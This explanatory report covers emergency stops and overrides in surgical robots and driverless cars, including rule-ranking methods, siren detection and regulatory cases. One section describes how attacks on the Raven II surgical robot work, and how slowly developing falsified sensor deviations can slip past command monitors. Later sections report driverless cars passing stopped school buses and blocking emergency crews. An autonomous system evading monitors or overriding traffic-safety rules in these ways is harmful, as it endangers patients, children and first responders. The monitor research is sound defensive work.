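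A team may also need to undock a robot that is working properly, because the patient is bleeding heavily or has gone into cardiac arrest. Ryan, Shakir and Francis (2026), in *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery*, put the conversion rate in robotic surgery at about 1%. They asked 52 practitioners from ten countries how a team should undock in an emergency, and revised the proposed statements over several rounds of voting. Thirty-seven statements each had the support of at least 80% of those who voted on them.

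If there is time to follow a sequence, the surgeon declares the emergency and says which arm, if any, is controlling the bleeding. The team repeats aloud which arm nobody may touch. That arm stays in place until the team has another way to control the bleeding. All 40 voters supported this last rule.

An earlier version of this rule would have required the team to first insert a new port for a hand-held instrument, but only two-thirds of the panel agreed. Some respondents pointed out that the instrument could use a port that a robot arm had just left. Others said that the arm usually holds on until the surgeon has opened the patient.

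The best emergency mode in this case is therefore a mixed one, in which one arm keeps its grip while people remove the others. An emergency stop that cuts power to every arm could prevent this.

If nobody can control the bleeding, or the patient's heart or breathing is failing, the bedside team removes the instruments at once. Even then, they should wait for the console surgeon's explicit instruction, because the surgeon may be the only person who knows what each instrument is holding.

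On some systems, an interlock prevents the cart from moving while any arm is attached to a cannula, so that the cart cannot drag an instrument through the patient. *Standardising robotic system setup* warns that the interlock may also block the cart if a hurried team has pulled the cannula out of the patient with the arm still attached. A team that does not know this could lose time trying to move a cart that no longer endangers the patient.

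### How long it takes

In the drills described in *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery*, undocking took an average of 20.8 seconds with a da Vinci and 41.0 seconds with another system. Over three rounds of training, the average time to start cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) fell from 58.2 to 31.8 seconds. The difference in undocking times had no statistically significant effect on the time to CPR, so practice may matter more than the choice of robot.

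Training also sped up conversion to open surgery. *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery* summarizes a series of 20 simulated emergencies during prostate removal, in which the time to conversion fell by 55%. About 70% of the errors involved the order of tasks, and 50% involved people getting in each other's way or loss of sterility (the categories overlap).

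If an injured vessel loses half a liter of blood a minute, the patient would lose about 170 ml during a 21-second undocking and 340 ml during a 41-second one. To plan a trial, Ryan and colleagues assume that it takes an average of 180 seconds to reach the patient after the emergency is declared, but they have not measured this. In that time, the patient would lose 1.5 liters, almost a third of an adult's blood. If a robot arm keeps the vessel closed until the team is ready, the patient may lose very little, so a reliable hold can matter more than a fast undocking.

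Nobody has yet tested Ryan and colleagues' rules in use. Two-thirds of the panel had experienced an emergency undocking, but none gave their main role as scrub or circulating practitioner. Under the rules, circulating staff are supposed to move the cart. The researchers chose the order of the steps themselves, without a panel vote. A planned trial would compare about 28 teams that have practiced the rules with 28 that follow their local procedures, all in simulated emergencies.

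The division of tasks in an emergency is also unsettled. Ryan and colleagues postponed allocating some tasks until a later round, and the panel in *Standardising robotic system setup* did not agree that teams should assign emergency roles in every briefing before surgery. Ballas, Cesta and colleagues (2019) note in *Emergency Undocking Curriculum in Robotic Surgery* that conventional training typically leaves these roles out.

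### Fault reports from the United States

The largest body of evidence on how surgical robots fail in use covers only 2000 to 2013. Alemzadeh and colleagues wrote software to analyze reports in a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) database, then checked its results by hand. They found 10,624 reports about robotic surgery, including reports of 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 device malfunctions. US surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic procedures in that period.

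Three categories of malfunction are especially relevant to emergency stops:

| Malfunction | Reports | Injuries and deaths | Team reset the system | Team converted | Team rescheduled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System error | 536 | 24 | 43% | 62% | 25% |
| Lost or blurred video | 275 | 18 | 19% | 53% | 34% |
| Instrument moved unintentionally or did not work | 1,078 | 54 | 3% | 9% | 2% |

The percentages overlap because a team could, for example, try a reset and then convert. About one in 20 reports of system errors involved an injury or death, roughly the same share as reports of instruments that moved unintentionally or failed to work. But system errors led to conversion about seven times as often. These figures suggest that the main drawback of a safety stop was usually an interrupted operation, though they don't measure how many injuries the stops prevented.

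In one report, a component failed during a heart or lung operation, and the robot correctly detected that it could not continue. The surgeon decided to operate the camera by hand instead of switching to another surgical technique. The procedure became very long, the gas that kept the operating space open escaped, and the patient was injured. Alemzadeh and colleagues also identify inadequate training and troubleshooting procedures as contributing factors.

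Faults are much easier to handle before the operation. In 1,019 of the reports, the team discovered the malfunction before starting, and had to reschedule only 20 procedures and convert two to another technique. The team can safely switch the robot off at that stage, so thorough checks before the first incision can prevent them from having to decide how to stop during surgery.

The database gives a rough lower limit for the number of problems. Manufacturers and distributors submitted about 98% of the reports, and the other 2% were voluntary. A manufacturer may never learn of a fault if the hospital restarts the robot and carries on. The reports imply malfunctions in 0.46% of procedures, but studies by individual hospitals found an average of 3%.

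Changes in the number of reports are also hard to interpret. The manufacturer changed its reporting practices in 2012, and media coverage in 2013 probably led to more reports. The rate of reported injuries and deaths stayed fairly constant from 2007, at about 83 per 100,000 procedures. The robot did not cause all of these injuries and deaths. In a sample of 86 deaths, half were reported as due to the inherent risks of surgery, and almost a third had no reported cause.

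*Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a later review, still calls these data the most comprehensive available. Newer counts cover narrower fields. In *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) found 546 events in FDA reports on robotic hip replacement from 2017 to 2021, of which 304 (56%) were hardware failures during surgery. Hip robots work on bone, and the surgeon can often finish by hand, so these figures are of little use for understanding stops during soft-tissue surgery.

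### Checking commands before the arm moves

Someone outside the operating room can also trigger an emergency stop. *To Make a Robot Secure* (2015) examined the Raven II, an open research robot for remote surgery, and showed that interference with its network connection could set off the stop. The stop is meant to protect the patient from dangerous movements, but anyone who can trigger it repeatedly can keep the surgeon from operating, even without controlling an instrument.

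A monitor can reduce both dangers if it identifies a bad command early enough to block it without stopping the whole robot. *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (Zhang, Afroze and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier monitor of this kind. It reads each command before the motors receive it, uses a model of the motors and joints to predict the next movement, and raises an alarm if the predicted change is too large. The Simplex architecture uses the same idea.

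Such a monitor can still miss an attack that falsifies the robot's sensor readings. This is especially dangerous in an autonomous robot, because its software acts on those readings without a surgeon to notice that something looks wrong.

Zhang and colleagues therefore also analyzed the reported positions and motor forces. They added simulated deviations to recordings from a real Raven II and measured the smallest deviation a monitor could detect. They considered an error of up to 1 mm at the instrument tip acceptable. The monitor could detect sudden jumps well below this limit, but it could miss deviations of the same size that developed more slowly.

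Normal motion is never perfectly predictable, which limits what any monitor can detect. On one joint, the movement between successive readings had a standard deviation of 0.17 degrees. A simple model based on motor force explained 56% of the variance, leaving an unexplained standard deviation of 0.11 degrees. A monitor that only compares the actual movement with this model's prediction can't reliably detect a deviation much smaller than 0.11 degrees. A neural network trained on the recordings detected sudden jumps of 0.019 degrees.

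"Detected" here means that the network scored the altered recording higher than a normal one in 90% of random pairs. A monitor that meets this criterion may still be useless in an operating room, because the criterion doesn't measure how often the monitor raises false alarms. The monitor checks every 227 milliseconds, or about 15,850 times an hour, so if it is wrong in one of every 1,000 checks on normal motion, it will raise about 16 false alarms an hour. Limiting false alarms to one in ten hours of surgery would require an error rate of about one in 158,500 checks.

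Zhang and colleagues found that limiting false alarms can change which deviations a monitor seems able to detect. A type that looked easiest to detect when they only compared scores could become undetectable at any size they tested.

Some dangerous deviations come from ordinary wear. During six hours with a 500 g load, the reported position of one joint drifted 0.8 degrees from the true one without any interference. If the instrument tip were 20 cm from the joint, the error there would be almost 3 mm. The fast monitor did not detect the drift because the change within each check was far smaller than normal variation. Zhang and colleagues propose a second, slower check that compares the reported position with an independent sensor about once an hour. They validated it on only one joint.

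The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what the robot does after each one. If it only discards a suspicious command and keeps the arm still until it receives a good one, the surgeon may hardly notice. If it locks every arm and requires a reset, even one false alarm per operation could be too many. A slow drift justifies a warning that lets the surgeon recalibrate the robot at a safe moment.

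### When the surgeon is far away

In remote surgery, the surgeon may be in another city, and the connection may be slow or fail. In 2001, surgeons in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg. The surgeon's hand movements took about 155 milliseconds to appear on the screen. *To Make a Robot Secure* predicted that future operations would combine public networks with temporary wireless and satellite links, which can be slower and less reliable.

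Delay is dangerous because the surgeon sees each mistake late. If the delay is 0.1 seconds and the instrument moves at 10 mm/s, it has moved 1 mm farther than the image shows. To keep this error within 1 mm, the robot could limit the instrument's speed to 1 mm divided by the delay. That gives about 6.5 mm/s for a delay of 0.155 seconds and 2 mm/s for 0.5 seconds. The surgeon's reaction time adds to the error, as it does in an ordinary robotic operation. When the delay makes the permitted speed too low for the task, it is better to hold position and wait or convert.

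If the link is lost completely, a robot that follows position commands stays at the last position it received. The danger comes when the link returns, because the instruments could jump to catch up if the surgeon's hands have moved in the meantime. An instrument that was moving at 10 mm/s has 1 mm to catch up after a gap of 0.1 seconds, but could have 20 mm after a gap of two seconds.

A designer could therefore let the robot ignore gaps in communication of up to 0.1 seconds and hold position after longer ones. The hold should latch, so that the robot discards old commands and stays still until the surgeon has realigned the controls with the instruments. It should also activate if only the video fails, because the surgeon's commands may still reach the robot while the screen shows an old image. The 0.1-second limit is an example, and a robot near a large artery would need a tighter limit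 than one closing a skin wound.

A surgical robot that is holding its position can wait before abandoning the operation. If most interruptions last a few seconds, waiting is better, just as a defibrillator can wait for a fast heart rhythm to end by itself. But if the patient is bleeding, the robot must wait only briefly or not at all. It often can't tell whether the patient is bleeding, so someone at the bedside has to decide whether to wait.

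In remote surgery, someone at the bedside needs more authority than Ryan and colleagues' rules provide. Under those rules, the bedside team waits for the console surgeon's instruction before removing instruments, and the surgeon then scrubs in and comes to the table. A remote surgeon can't come to the table, and can't give the instruction if the link fails. The rules do allow a trained assistant to open the abdomen and pack it to control bleeding before the surgeon arrives. But a surgeon might never arrive in remote surgery, so the bedside team needs someone who can finish the operation. The team should also agree in advance how long to wait before that person takes over.

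### Taking over from an autonomous robot

An autonomous surgical robot makes its own movements while a surgeon supervises. The best-known recent example is SRT-H, a system from Johns Hopkins University that learned from demonstrations. One part of its software chooses the next step and describes it in words, and another carries out the movements. In 2025, it clipped and cut the duct and artery of eight pig gallbladders outside the body, without human help or failures. With only eight tests, the robot could still have a true failure rate of about 30%. The tests also could not show how it handles bleeding or movement from breathing, since neither occurs in a removed organ.

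A surgeon who only watches such a robot will often be too late to prevent an injury. On the Raven II, an arm completes 90% of a commanded movement in 9 to 26 milliseconds, which Zhang and colleagues describe as about a hundred times faster than a human can correct it. If the surgeon needs 1.5 seconds to notice a mistake and press the stop button, an instrument moving at 10 mm/s will travel 15 mm in that time. To limit that distance to 1 mm, the instrument could move no faster than about 0.7 mm/s, which would make most operations impractically slow. The surgeon's attention may also lapse, as the operator's did in the Uber crash.

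It may be better for the robot to let the surgeon decide before it takes an irreversible step. In gallbladder removal, the robot places clips on the artery before cutting it. If it pauses after placing the clips, the artery is closed but uncut, so the surgeon has plenty of time to inspect the clips. If it cuts without pausing and a clip then slips, the surgeon has only seconds to respond. Software that works in separate steps, as SRT-H does, has natural places for such pauses.

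The recoverable set applies here too, with a surgeon as the fallback controller. The robot should enter only states from which a surgeon could still take over safely, given the time the surgeon needs to understand the situation and reach the controls. A surgeon already at the console with a clear view can rescue the patient from many more situations than one who has to walk in from another room.

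The surgeon also needs to know what each arm is doing. In an ordinary robotic operation, the surgeon has placed the instruments and knows which arm is controlling the bleeding. An autonomous robot would have to provide this information. A system that plans in words could show it on a screen, but the surgeon should still check it against the camera image before releasing anything. The surgeon could also correct the robot by voice, but speaking a sentence takes longer than pressing a button, so voice is unsuitable for stopping a dangerous movement.

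If the robot pauses for approval too often, the operation takes longer and the surgeon may start approving steps without checking them. Developers would have to limit approval requests to the few steps where a mistake is both likely and hard to reverse.

A surgeon can take over from a robot more easily when already doing most of the work. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) studied a robot that assists with the thread while a surgeon sews, and concluded that this is feasible. The surgeon's hands are already at the wound, so if the robot stops, the surgeon or a human assistant can take the thread. Stopping is also fairly safe in several of the clinical uses of autonomous robots that Zhang and colleagues list, such as drawing blood, implanting hair and replacing a knee joint.

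Developers are looking for more training material for more difficult operations. *SurgVIL* (2026) uses openly available videos of surgery to train robots by imitation. But emergencies are rare, and a robot could watch thousands of operations without seeing a surgeon have to stop suddenly. Developers may have to teach emergency behavior separately, using simulations, or leave it to a simpler monitor that does not learn from the videos.

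## Which rule gives way when rules conflict

A driverless car is first in line at a red light when an ambulance comes up behind it. A pedestrian is on the crossing ahead, and a solid line separates the car from a bike lane on its right. The car has a duty to make way, but to do so it has to pass the stop line on red and cross the solid line.

If a car can make way for an emergency vehicle only by crossing a stop line, software that treats every rule as an absolute limit finds no permitted plan. It would probably stand still by default, which breaks the duty to make way, even though nobody has decided that this duty matters least. The wording of the duty doesn't resolve the conflict. According to *Cross-Border Legal Adaptation of Autonomous Vehicle Design* (2025), British and American traffic rules both require drivers to give way to emergency vehicles "when safe to do so", which leaves open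 whether moving a few meters past a stop line is safe.

### Ranking the rules

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues describe a method they developed for driverless cars at their company, nuTonomy. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule is a formula that scores how badly a plan breaks it, and a score of zero means the plan complies. For a speed limit, the score could be the time the car spends above the limit, so a car that has to speed will do so as briefly as possible. For collisions with people, it could be the kinetic energy the car transfers to their bodies. The method rules out no plan in advance, so the car can always choose the least bad one.

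Plan x is at least as good as plan y if, for every rule that x breaks more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x breaks less. When the rules form a single ranking from most to least important, the software compares the plans on the top rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie.

In the ambulance example, the car has three plans. It can stay, drive straight through, or edge forward and to the right. Edging takes it into an empty waiting area for cyclists between the stop line and the crossing, and partly into the bike lane, so the ambulance can pass on its left. The scores are invented:

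| Rule, from highest to lowest rank | Stay | Edge over the line | Drive through |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collision (speed at which the car hits someone) | 0 | 0 | 4 m/s |
| Make way (time the car blocks the ambulance) | 30 s | 5 s | 2 s |
| Red light (distance past the stop line) | 0 | 4 m | 20 m |
| Lane marking (distance over the solid line) | 0 | 1 m | 0 |
| Comfort (hardest acceleration) | 0 | 1 m/s² | 3 m/s² |

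Driving through loses on the first rule. The other two plans tie on that rule, so the duty to make way decides between them, and edging over the line wins with 5 seconds against 30. The red light, the solid line and the passengers' comfort no longer affect the choice.

The result depends on some of the ranks but not on others:

| Neighboring rules that swap ranks | Winning plan |
|---|---|
| No collision and make way | Drive through |
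| Make way and red light | Stay |
| Red light and lane marking | Edge over the line |
| Lane marking and comfort | Edge over the line |

Nobody would defend the first swap, but the second is a legal choice that could differ between countries. Censi and colleagues showed a similar effect with their planning software, which had to steer a car past a stationary vehicle. When keeping a clear distance ranked above staying in the lane, the car crossed the lane boundary. When they swapped the two rules, it stayed in its lane and passed closer to the vehicle.

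### Exceptions to a general rule

Lawyers would more often describe the same case as a general rule with an exception. Defeasible logic works this way, and a paper in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) applies it to traffic rules. A defeasible rule holds unless contrary evidence defeats it, and a "superiority relation" determines which of two conflicting rules prevails. Often the more specific rule does. For the car at the red light, the rules might be:

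1. A car must not pass the stop line on red.
2. It may do so if an emergency vehicle behind it cannot get through otherwise.
3. It may not do so, even then, if someone is in its path.

Rule 2 permits edging over the line, because the car stops before it reaches the pedestrian. Rule 3 forbids driving through.

*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys this field and describes a system that layers exceptions over a base rule. The base rule forbids crossing a solid line, and an exception allows it if the car is carefully passing a stalled vehicle. A monitor built on these layers can distinguish a justified violation from an unjustified one and record the reason, which helps crash investigators.

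An exception applies only in the circumstances it names, whereas a rulebook that ranks making way for emergency vehicles above stopping at red lights does so in every case. But exceptions only sort plans into permitted and forbidden ones, so they can't determine which of two plans is better if both are permitted or neither is. The two methods therefore complement each other, since exceptions can determine which rules apply and a ranking can then be used to choose among the remaining plans.

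The ranking itself can also change with the circumstances, which makes an override a temporary change in the order of the rules. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, put rules into groups and reorder the groups. For example, if the driverless vehicle is an ambulance on duty, making progress can rank above the rules of the road, so it may drive against traffic. If a vehicle's brakes are weak, rules about keeping a distance become more important.

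### Adding up the violations

Many developers instead multiply each violation by a weight and choose the plan with the lowest total. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) treats this as the special case of a rulebook where all rules have the same rank. Chang and colleagues name several well-known driving benchmarks that combine collisions, progress and comfort into one score this way.

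Suppose the weights are 20 for each m/s of impact speed, 1 for each second of delay, 2 for each meter past the stop line, 3 for each meter over the solid line and 1 for each m/s² of acceleration. Staying then has a penalty of 30, edging over the line 5 + 8 + 3 + 1 = 17, and driving through 80 + 2 + 40 + 3 = 125, so edging is again the best option. If the light were about to change and the ambulance would wait only 10 seconds, the penalty for staying would drop to 10 and the car would stay, which seems sensible. The strict ranking would still send it over the line.

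Now suppose cyclists fill the bike lane, so the car can't edge over, and the light is stuck and would hold up the ambulance for three minutes. Staying carries a penalty of 180 and hitting the pedestrian a penalty of 125, so the car drives into the pedestrian. The designer can prevent this by giving collisions a much higher weight, but has to foresee every such combination. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) object in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* that suitable weights vary greatly between scenarios and are easy to misinterpret.

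### How much of the law is in the software

All of these methods need traffic law in a form a machine can check, and most researchers have translated only small parts of it. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) covers dual carriageways and tests its rules on a public dataset. *Road Traffic Law Adaptive Decision-making for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022) uses traffic lights, lanes reserved for the Olympics, and overtaking as examples. It writes each law as a trigger and a duty, so a red light in the car's lane triggers the duty not to pass the stop line.

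Censi and colleagues used about 15 rules in their production software, which covered a limited operating area. They estimated that covering Massachusetts or Singapore completely would take about 200 rules, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals.

Chang and colleagues call their 19 rules the most extensive formalized collection so far. The rules cover collisions, distances, speed, lanes, progress and comfort, but not red lights or making way for an ambulance, so they could not describe the conflict at the crossing. The researchers compared their ranking with the preferences of people who had judged pairs of possible maneuvers in 92 traffic scenes. The ranking agreed with the majority in 80.9% of cases, nearly as often as a typical individual judge, who agreed with the majority about 84% of the time.

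The exact wording of a rule also matters. When Chang and colleagues counted a car as being on the correct side of the road if its center was there, rather than its whole body, the preferred maneuver changed in 69 comparisons. Whether the car that edges over a solid line has crossed it similarly depends on which definition the rule uses.

Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, cover much more text. They divided four Chinese traffic laws and a national standard into 310 provisions and trained a language model to match each provision to the road features and situations it applies to. On average, the model found 95% of the correct matches, and 76% of the matches it proposed were correct. Without the training, it found about as many correct matches, but only 19% of those it proposed were correct. Jian and colleagues then derived driving requirements for a dataset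 of 5,897 recorded scenarios and tried a compliance monitor on board a vehicle. Their method sorts the requirements into things the car must do and things it must not do, but does not rank them when they conflict, as they would if an ambulance at a red light produced one of each.

*DriveCombo* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested conflicts of this kind with about 70,000 multiple-choice questions, based on traffic rules from five countries and scenes built in a driving simulator. At the hardest level, one rule requires an action that another forbids. The 14 models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, generally did worse as the questions became more complex, and the decline was steepest for rule conflicts. Newer models may do better. Thirty human drivers answered a sample of the questions with more than 98% accuracy. The correct answers follow a fixed order of priority, so the test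 measures whether a model can apply that order, not whether the order is right.

### Small breaches of important rules

A weakness of strict rankings is that a tiny difference on a higher rule outweighs even a large difference on a lower one. If the pedestrian has left the crossing and no cross traffic is coming, none of the three plans causes a collision, so the choice depends on the duty to make way. Driving through now then ranks above edging over the line because it saves the ambulance three seconds, although the car goes 16 m farther on red. Halder and colleagues give a numerical example in which a difference of 0.001 on the higher rule outweighs a difference of 98 on the lower one.

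They fix this by sorting violations into bands and ignoring differences within a band. If all delays of up to 10 seconds fall into one band, edging over the line and driving through the red light rank equally on the duty to make way. The car then edges over the line, because that is the lesser violation of the red-light rule.

Bands also make the calculation easier, because the software can combine them into a single number that preserves the ranking. In one example, a car approaches a broken-down vehicle, and the rules, in order of priority, are to avoid a collision, make progress and stay in the lane. Halder and colleagues give the three band numbers weights of 32, 4 and 1. Passing the vehicle with a brief lane violation scores 5, staying in the lane with little progress scores 20, and hitting the vehicle scores 48. The weights preserve the ranking in this example because even the worst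 possible results on the lower rules total less than one step on a higher rule.

A drawback of the bands is their sharp cutoffs, which make delays of 2 and 9.9 seconds count as equal but not delays of 9.9 and 10.1 seconds. Bands can also reverse the order of two plans, as they are meant to when a difference is trivial. In 10,000 randomly generated test problems, Halder and colleagues found that more and narrower bands brought the results closer to the exact ranking. But very narrow bands bring back the original weakness, so someone still has to decide which differences are too small to matter.

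Probabilities make the problem worse. If the software estimates only a 1% chance that the siren is real, the expected delay is 0.3 seconds if the car stays and 0.05 seconds if it edges over the line. Under a strict ranking, the car still edges over, so the duty to make way should count only once the evidence for the siren has passed a threshold. Similarly, a car that strictly followed the top rule, to minimize collision risk, might never move, because moving nearly always carries a slightly higher risk than standing still. The car has to treat very small risks as equal.

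### Plans that the ranking cannot separate

Suppose a rulebook's designers rank avoiding collisions first but can't agree whether making way matters more than obeying the red light. Driving through is still ruled out, but staying and edging over the line can't be ranked against each other, because each does better on one of the two unranked rules. Halder and colleagues raise this as a drawback because the car must still choose an action.

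Censi and colleagues consider it an advantage to leave some rules unranked. Regulators can set the few priorities that matter to the public, and each manufacturer can fill in the rest. Adding a priority between two unranked rules never reverses a preference that the rulebook already contains. Letting manufacturers decide works well for details such as how much room to leave when passing a parked car. It works less well at the red light, where an ambulance driver would not know whether the car ahead was going to move.

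An experiment by Censi and colleagues shows why they want public rules for safety and liability. They gave the planning software false information that two vehicles had suddenly appeared 12 m ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly toward the car. The car, traveling at 9.5 m/s, could not brake hard enough to avoid a collision. When all collisions ranked equally, it swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to brake and would hit the other vehicle at a lower speed. When collisions for which the car was at fault ranked higher, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving on the wrong side. The second ranking protects the company from blame but makes the impact harder. Censi and colleagues argue that engineers should not make such choices by themselves.

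### Situations that nobody listed

No list of exceptions can cover every conflict between rules. Nineteen rules form 171 pairs, and each pair might conflict in several ways depending on the road, the weather and the people nearby. Halder and colleagues call listing all the combinations cumbersome and often intractable. A language model could read the law as needed, but Manas and colleagues warn that it might invent rules or misread exceptions.

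A ranking gives an answer for any conflict between its rules without such a list, though the answer may be poor. In one of Chang and colleagues' scenes, several pedestrians came close to the car. Under the standard ranking, the car should have swerved to give them more room, but most people wanted it to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the situation. When the researchers chose the best ranking for each scene separately, agreement with human preferences rose to about 85%. They apparently chose and scored these rankings on the same comparisons, so the gain may be smaller in new scenes.

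Halder and colleagues also suggest that a safety operator or an automatic checker should approve any plan that deliberately breaks a rule. If approval is refused, the car carries out a fail-safe maneuver that at least avoids a collision. Human approval could create the same kind of backlog as during the San Francisco power cut if many cars requested it at once. An ambulance also can't wait long for an answer, so an automatic checker is more practical for common cases.

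### A reason to fake an emergency

If a siren can make a car pass a red light, someone could fake a siren to make it do so. Authentication can make this harder, and designers can also limit what a fake siren can make the car do. The exception might let the car move at no more than 5 km/h and no farther than 5 m past the stop line, never onto the crossing, and for only 20 seconds unless the evidence of an ambulance persists. At that speed, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² stops within about 20 cm once the brakes act. A fake siren could then move the car a few meters but could not send it into cross traffic. The European rules for running a machine without its guard similarly limit what the machine can do.

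In a rulebook, these limits belong directly below the rule against collisions. The car would then only edge over the line, even if the crossing were empty, because driving through would break the limits. But a real ambulance may sometimes need more room than the limits allow, and it would then have to wait.

The car could still be manipulated if the exception were removed. Manas and colleagues point out that aggressive drivers may exploit cars that follow the rules too strictly, for instance by pushing in front of a car they know will always yield.

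## Sirens, school buses and orders from officials

To make way for an ambulance or obey a police officer, a driverless car has to recognize them, work out what they want and determine whether they have the authority to require it. A human driver who sees firefighters dragging a hose across a street knows at once that the street is closed. A driverless car has to infer this from sounds, images and messages, each of which provides only part of the information it needs.

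### Sirens

A car can tell where a siren is coming from if it has several microphones, because the sound reaches the nearest one first. For two microphones, the delay is:

Δt = d × cos θ / c

Here d is the distance between the microphones, c is the speed of sound (about 343 m/s), and θ is the angle between the line through the microphones and the direction of the siren. If one microphone is 1 m behind the other, a siren directly behind the car reaches the rear one 2.9 ms earlier. At 60 degrees from that line, the delay is 1.5 ms. The delay is the same whether the siren is on the left or the right, so the car needs at least one more microphone, away from the line, to distinguish the two.

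The calculation assumes that the sound travels straight to the car. When a building blocks the direct path, the loudest sound may be an echo, and the software then places the siren at the wall that reflected it. Distance is even harder to judge. In the open, a siren becomes 6 decibels quieter each time its distance doubles, so a building that reduces the sound by 12 decibels makes the siren seem four times as far away as it is.

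Pitch can also indicate whether a siren is approaching or moving away. A siren that approaches a stationary car at 20 m/s sounds about 6% higher than it would at rest, and about 5.5% lower once it is moving away. Many sirens vary in pitch by much more than that, so the 6% rise is hard to detect. The drop of about 11% as the ambulance passes is easier to detect because the software can compare the siren's pitch before and after. Pitch may therefore be more useful for ending the override than for starting it.

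### Lights and hand signals

A camera can show which vehicle has its emergency lights on and where it is, but a single image is not enough to tell whether a light is flashing. The two red lamps on an American school bus flash alternately, 60 to 120 times a minute, so one may be dark in any image. At the slowest rate, the software has to compare images over a full second to be sure. Glare from the lights can also hide the vehicle.

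Even when the software recognizes emergency lights, it has to choose how to respond. A moving ambulance needs room to pass, a parked fire engine may mean the street is closed, and a police officer driving behind the car may want it to stop.

Hand signals are harder still to interpret. The software has to find the person, estimate the positions of the shoulders, elbows and wrists, track them for a second or two and match the movement to a meaning such as "stop" or "come on". It then has to decide whether the person is signalling to this car or the one beside it, and whether they have the authority to do so. A uniform helps, but road workers and event staff also wear reflective vests, and some police officers wear plain clothes.

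The car can stop for anyone who holds up a palm without checking whether they have the authority to direct traffic. But before it follows someone's wave through a red light, it needs good evidence that the person is a police officer.

### Digital alerts

An ambulance can also send its position, direction and status to nearby cars by radio, either directly or through a service on the mobile network. The alert can arrive before the siren is audible and is unaffected by buildings that would distort the sound. But it may be out of date. If the message is two seconds old, an ambulance traveling at 20 m/s is 40 m from its reported position.

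The absence of an alert also doesn't mean there is no emergency. A fire engine may come from a neighboring county that does not use the service, and a police officer on foot probably has no transmitter.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Siren | An emergency vehicle is probably nearby, in roughly this direction | Whether it is genuine, and whether this car is in its way |
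| Flashing lights | Which vehicle has its lights on, and where it is | Whether to stop, pass or keep out |
| Hand signal | What the person wants | Whether the person has authority and means this car |
| Digital alert | Where a registered vehicle is and whether it is on a call | Vehicles outside the service, and instructions from people on foot |

The best evidence is a combination of signals, because a siren behind the car, red lights in the rear camera and a matching digital alert are unlikely to share a cause other than an emergency vehicle. At an emergency scene, however, the car may have only a few traffic cones and a firefighter's wave to go by.

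### Interference with emergency crews

On July 8, 2026, Jonathan Morrison, the head of the federal vehicle safety regulator, wrote to the developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders (NHTSA, 2026). Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

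Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency", an engineering term for a design that cannot do its task even though no part has broken. He also said that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases".

In March 2026, during the response to a shooting in Austin, Texas, a police officer had to get into a Waymo and drive it away, according to *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (Moon, 2026). The officer could move the car quickly because it had a steering wheel, but had to leave other work to do it. Austin's emergency medical chief thought the incident had not affected patients. Officials have also complained about cars missing hand signals.

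NHTSA's letter doesn't give the number of incidents, so it can't show how often driverless cars get in the way or whether they do so more often than human drivers. California's motor vehicle department knew of stranded cars only from social media and news reports, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

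Under the state's new rules, companies must report each immobilization, including how long the car was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. A stop counts as an immobilization only if somebody has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely, so a car that holds up an ambulance for two minutes and then drives on by itself would not appear in the figures.

A survey of first responders may provide some of the missing evidence. Linda Lim, a doctoral researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, is asking police, fire and ambulance crews across the country about their encounters with driverless cars, according to Police1's *Survey asks police, fire and EMS*. People who had a bad experience may be more likely to answer, so the survey will be better at showing what goes wrong than how often it happens.

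### Stopped school buses

The best-documented failures involve school buses, because many buses carry cameras that record every vehicle that passes illegally. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has stopped with its red signals on, and to wait until the bus starts moving again, its driver signals them to proceed or the signals are turned off.

Waymo's cars often began to respond correctly to school buses, but the defect behind the company's December 2025 recall could make them pass a bus "after initially slowing or stopping", according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In these cases the override activated but ended too soon, which is especially dangerous because a child may take the stopped car as a sign that it is safe to cross. In one incident in Austin, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a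 student was crossing.

NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, and Waymo finished installing new software on November 17. Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026) reports that three days later, Austin's school district wrote that five incidents had occurred that month after software updates. The district asked Waymo to suspend service around schools at the start and end of the school day until the problem was solved, but Waymo refused.

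By late January 2026, Austin had recorded 23 violations and Atlanta nine, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). The NTSB, which cannot order a recall, then opened its own investigation. It expected the investigation to take 12 to 14 months.

Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, replied that none of the incidents involved a collision and that the cars safely handled thousands of encounters with school buses each week. He was confident that they did better than human drivers, who committed more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

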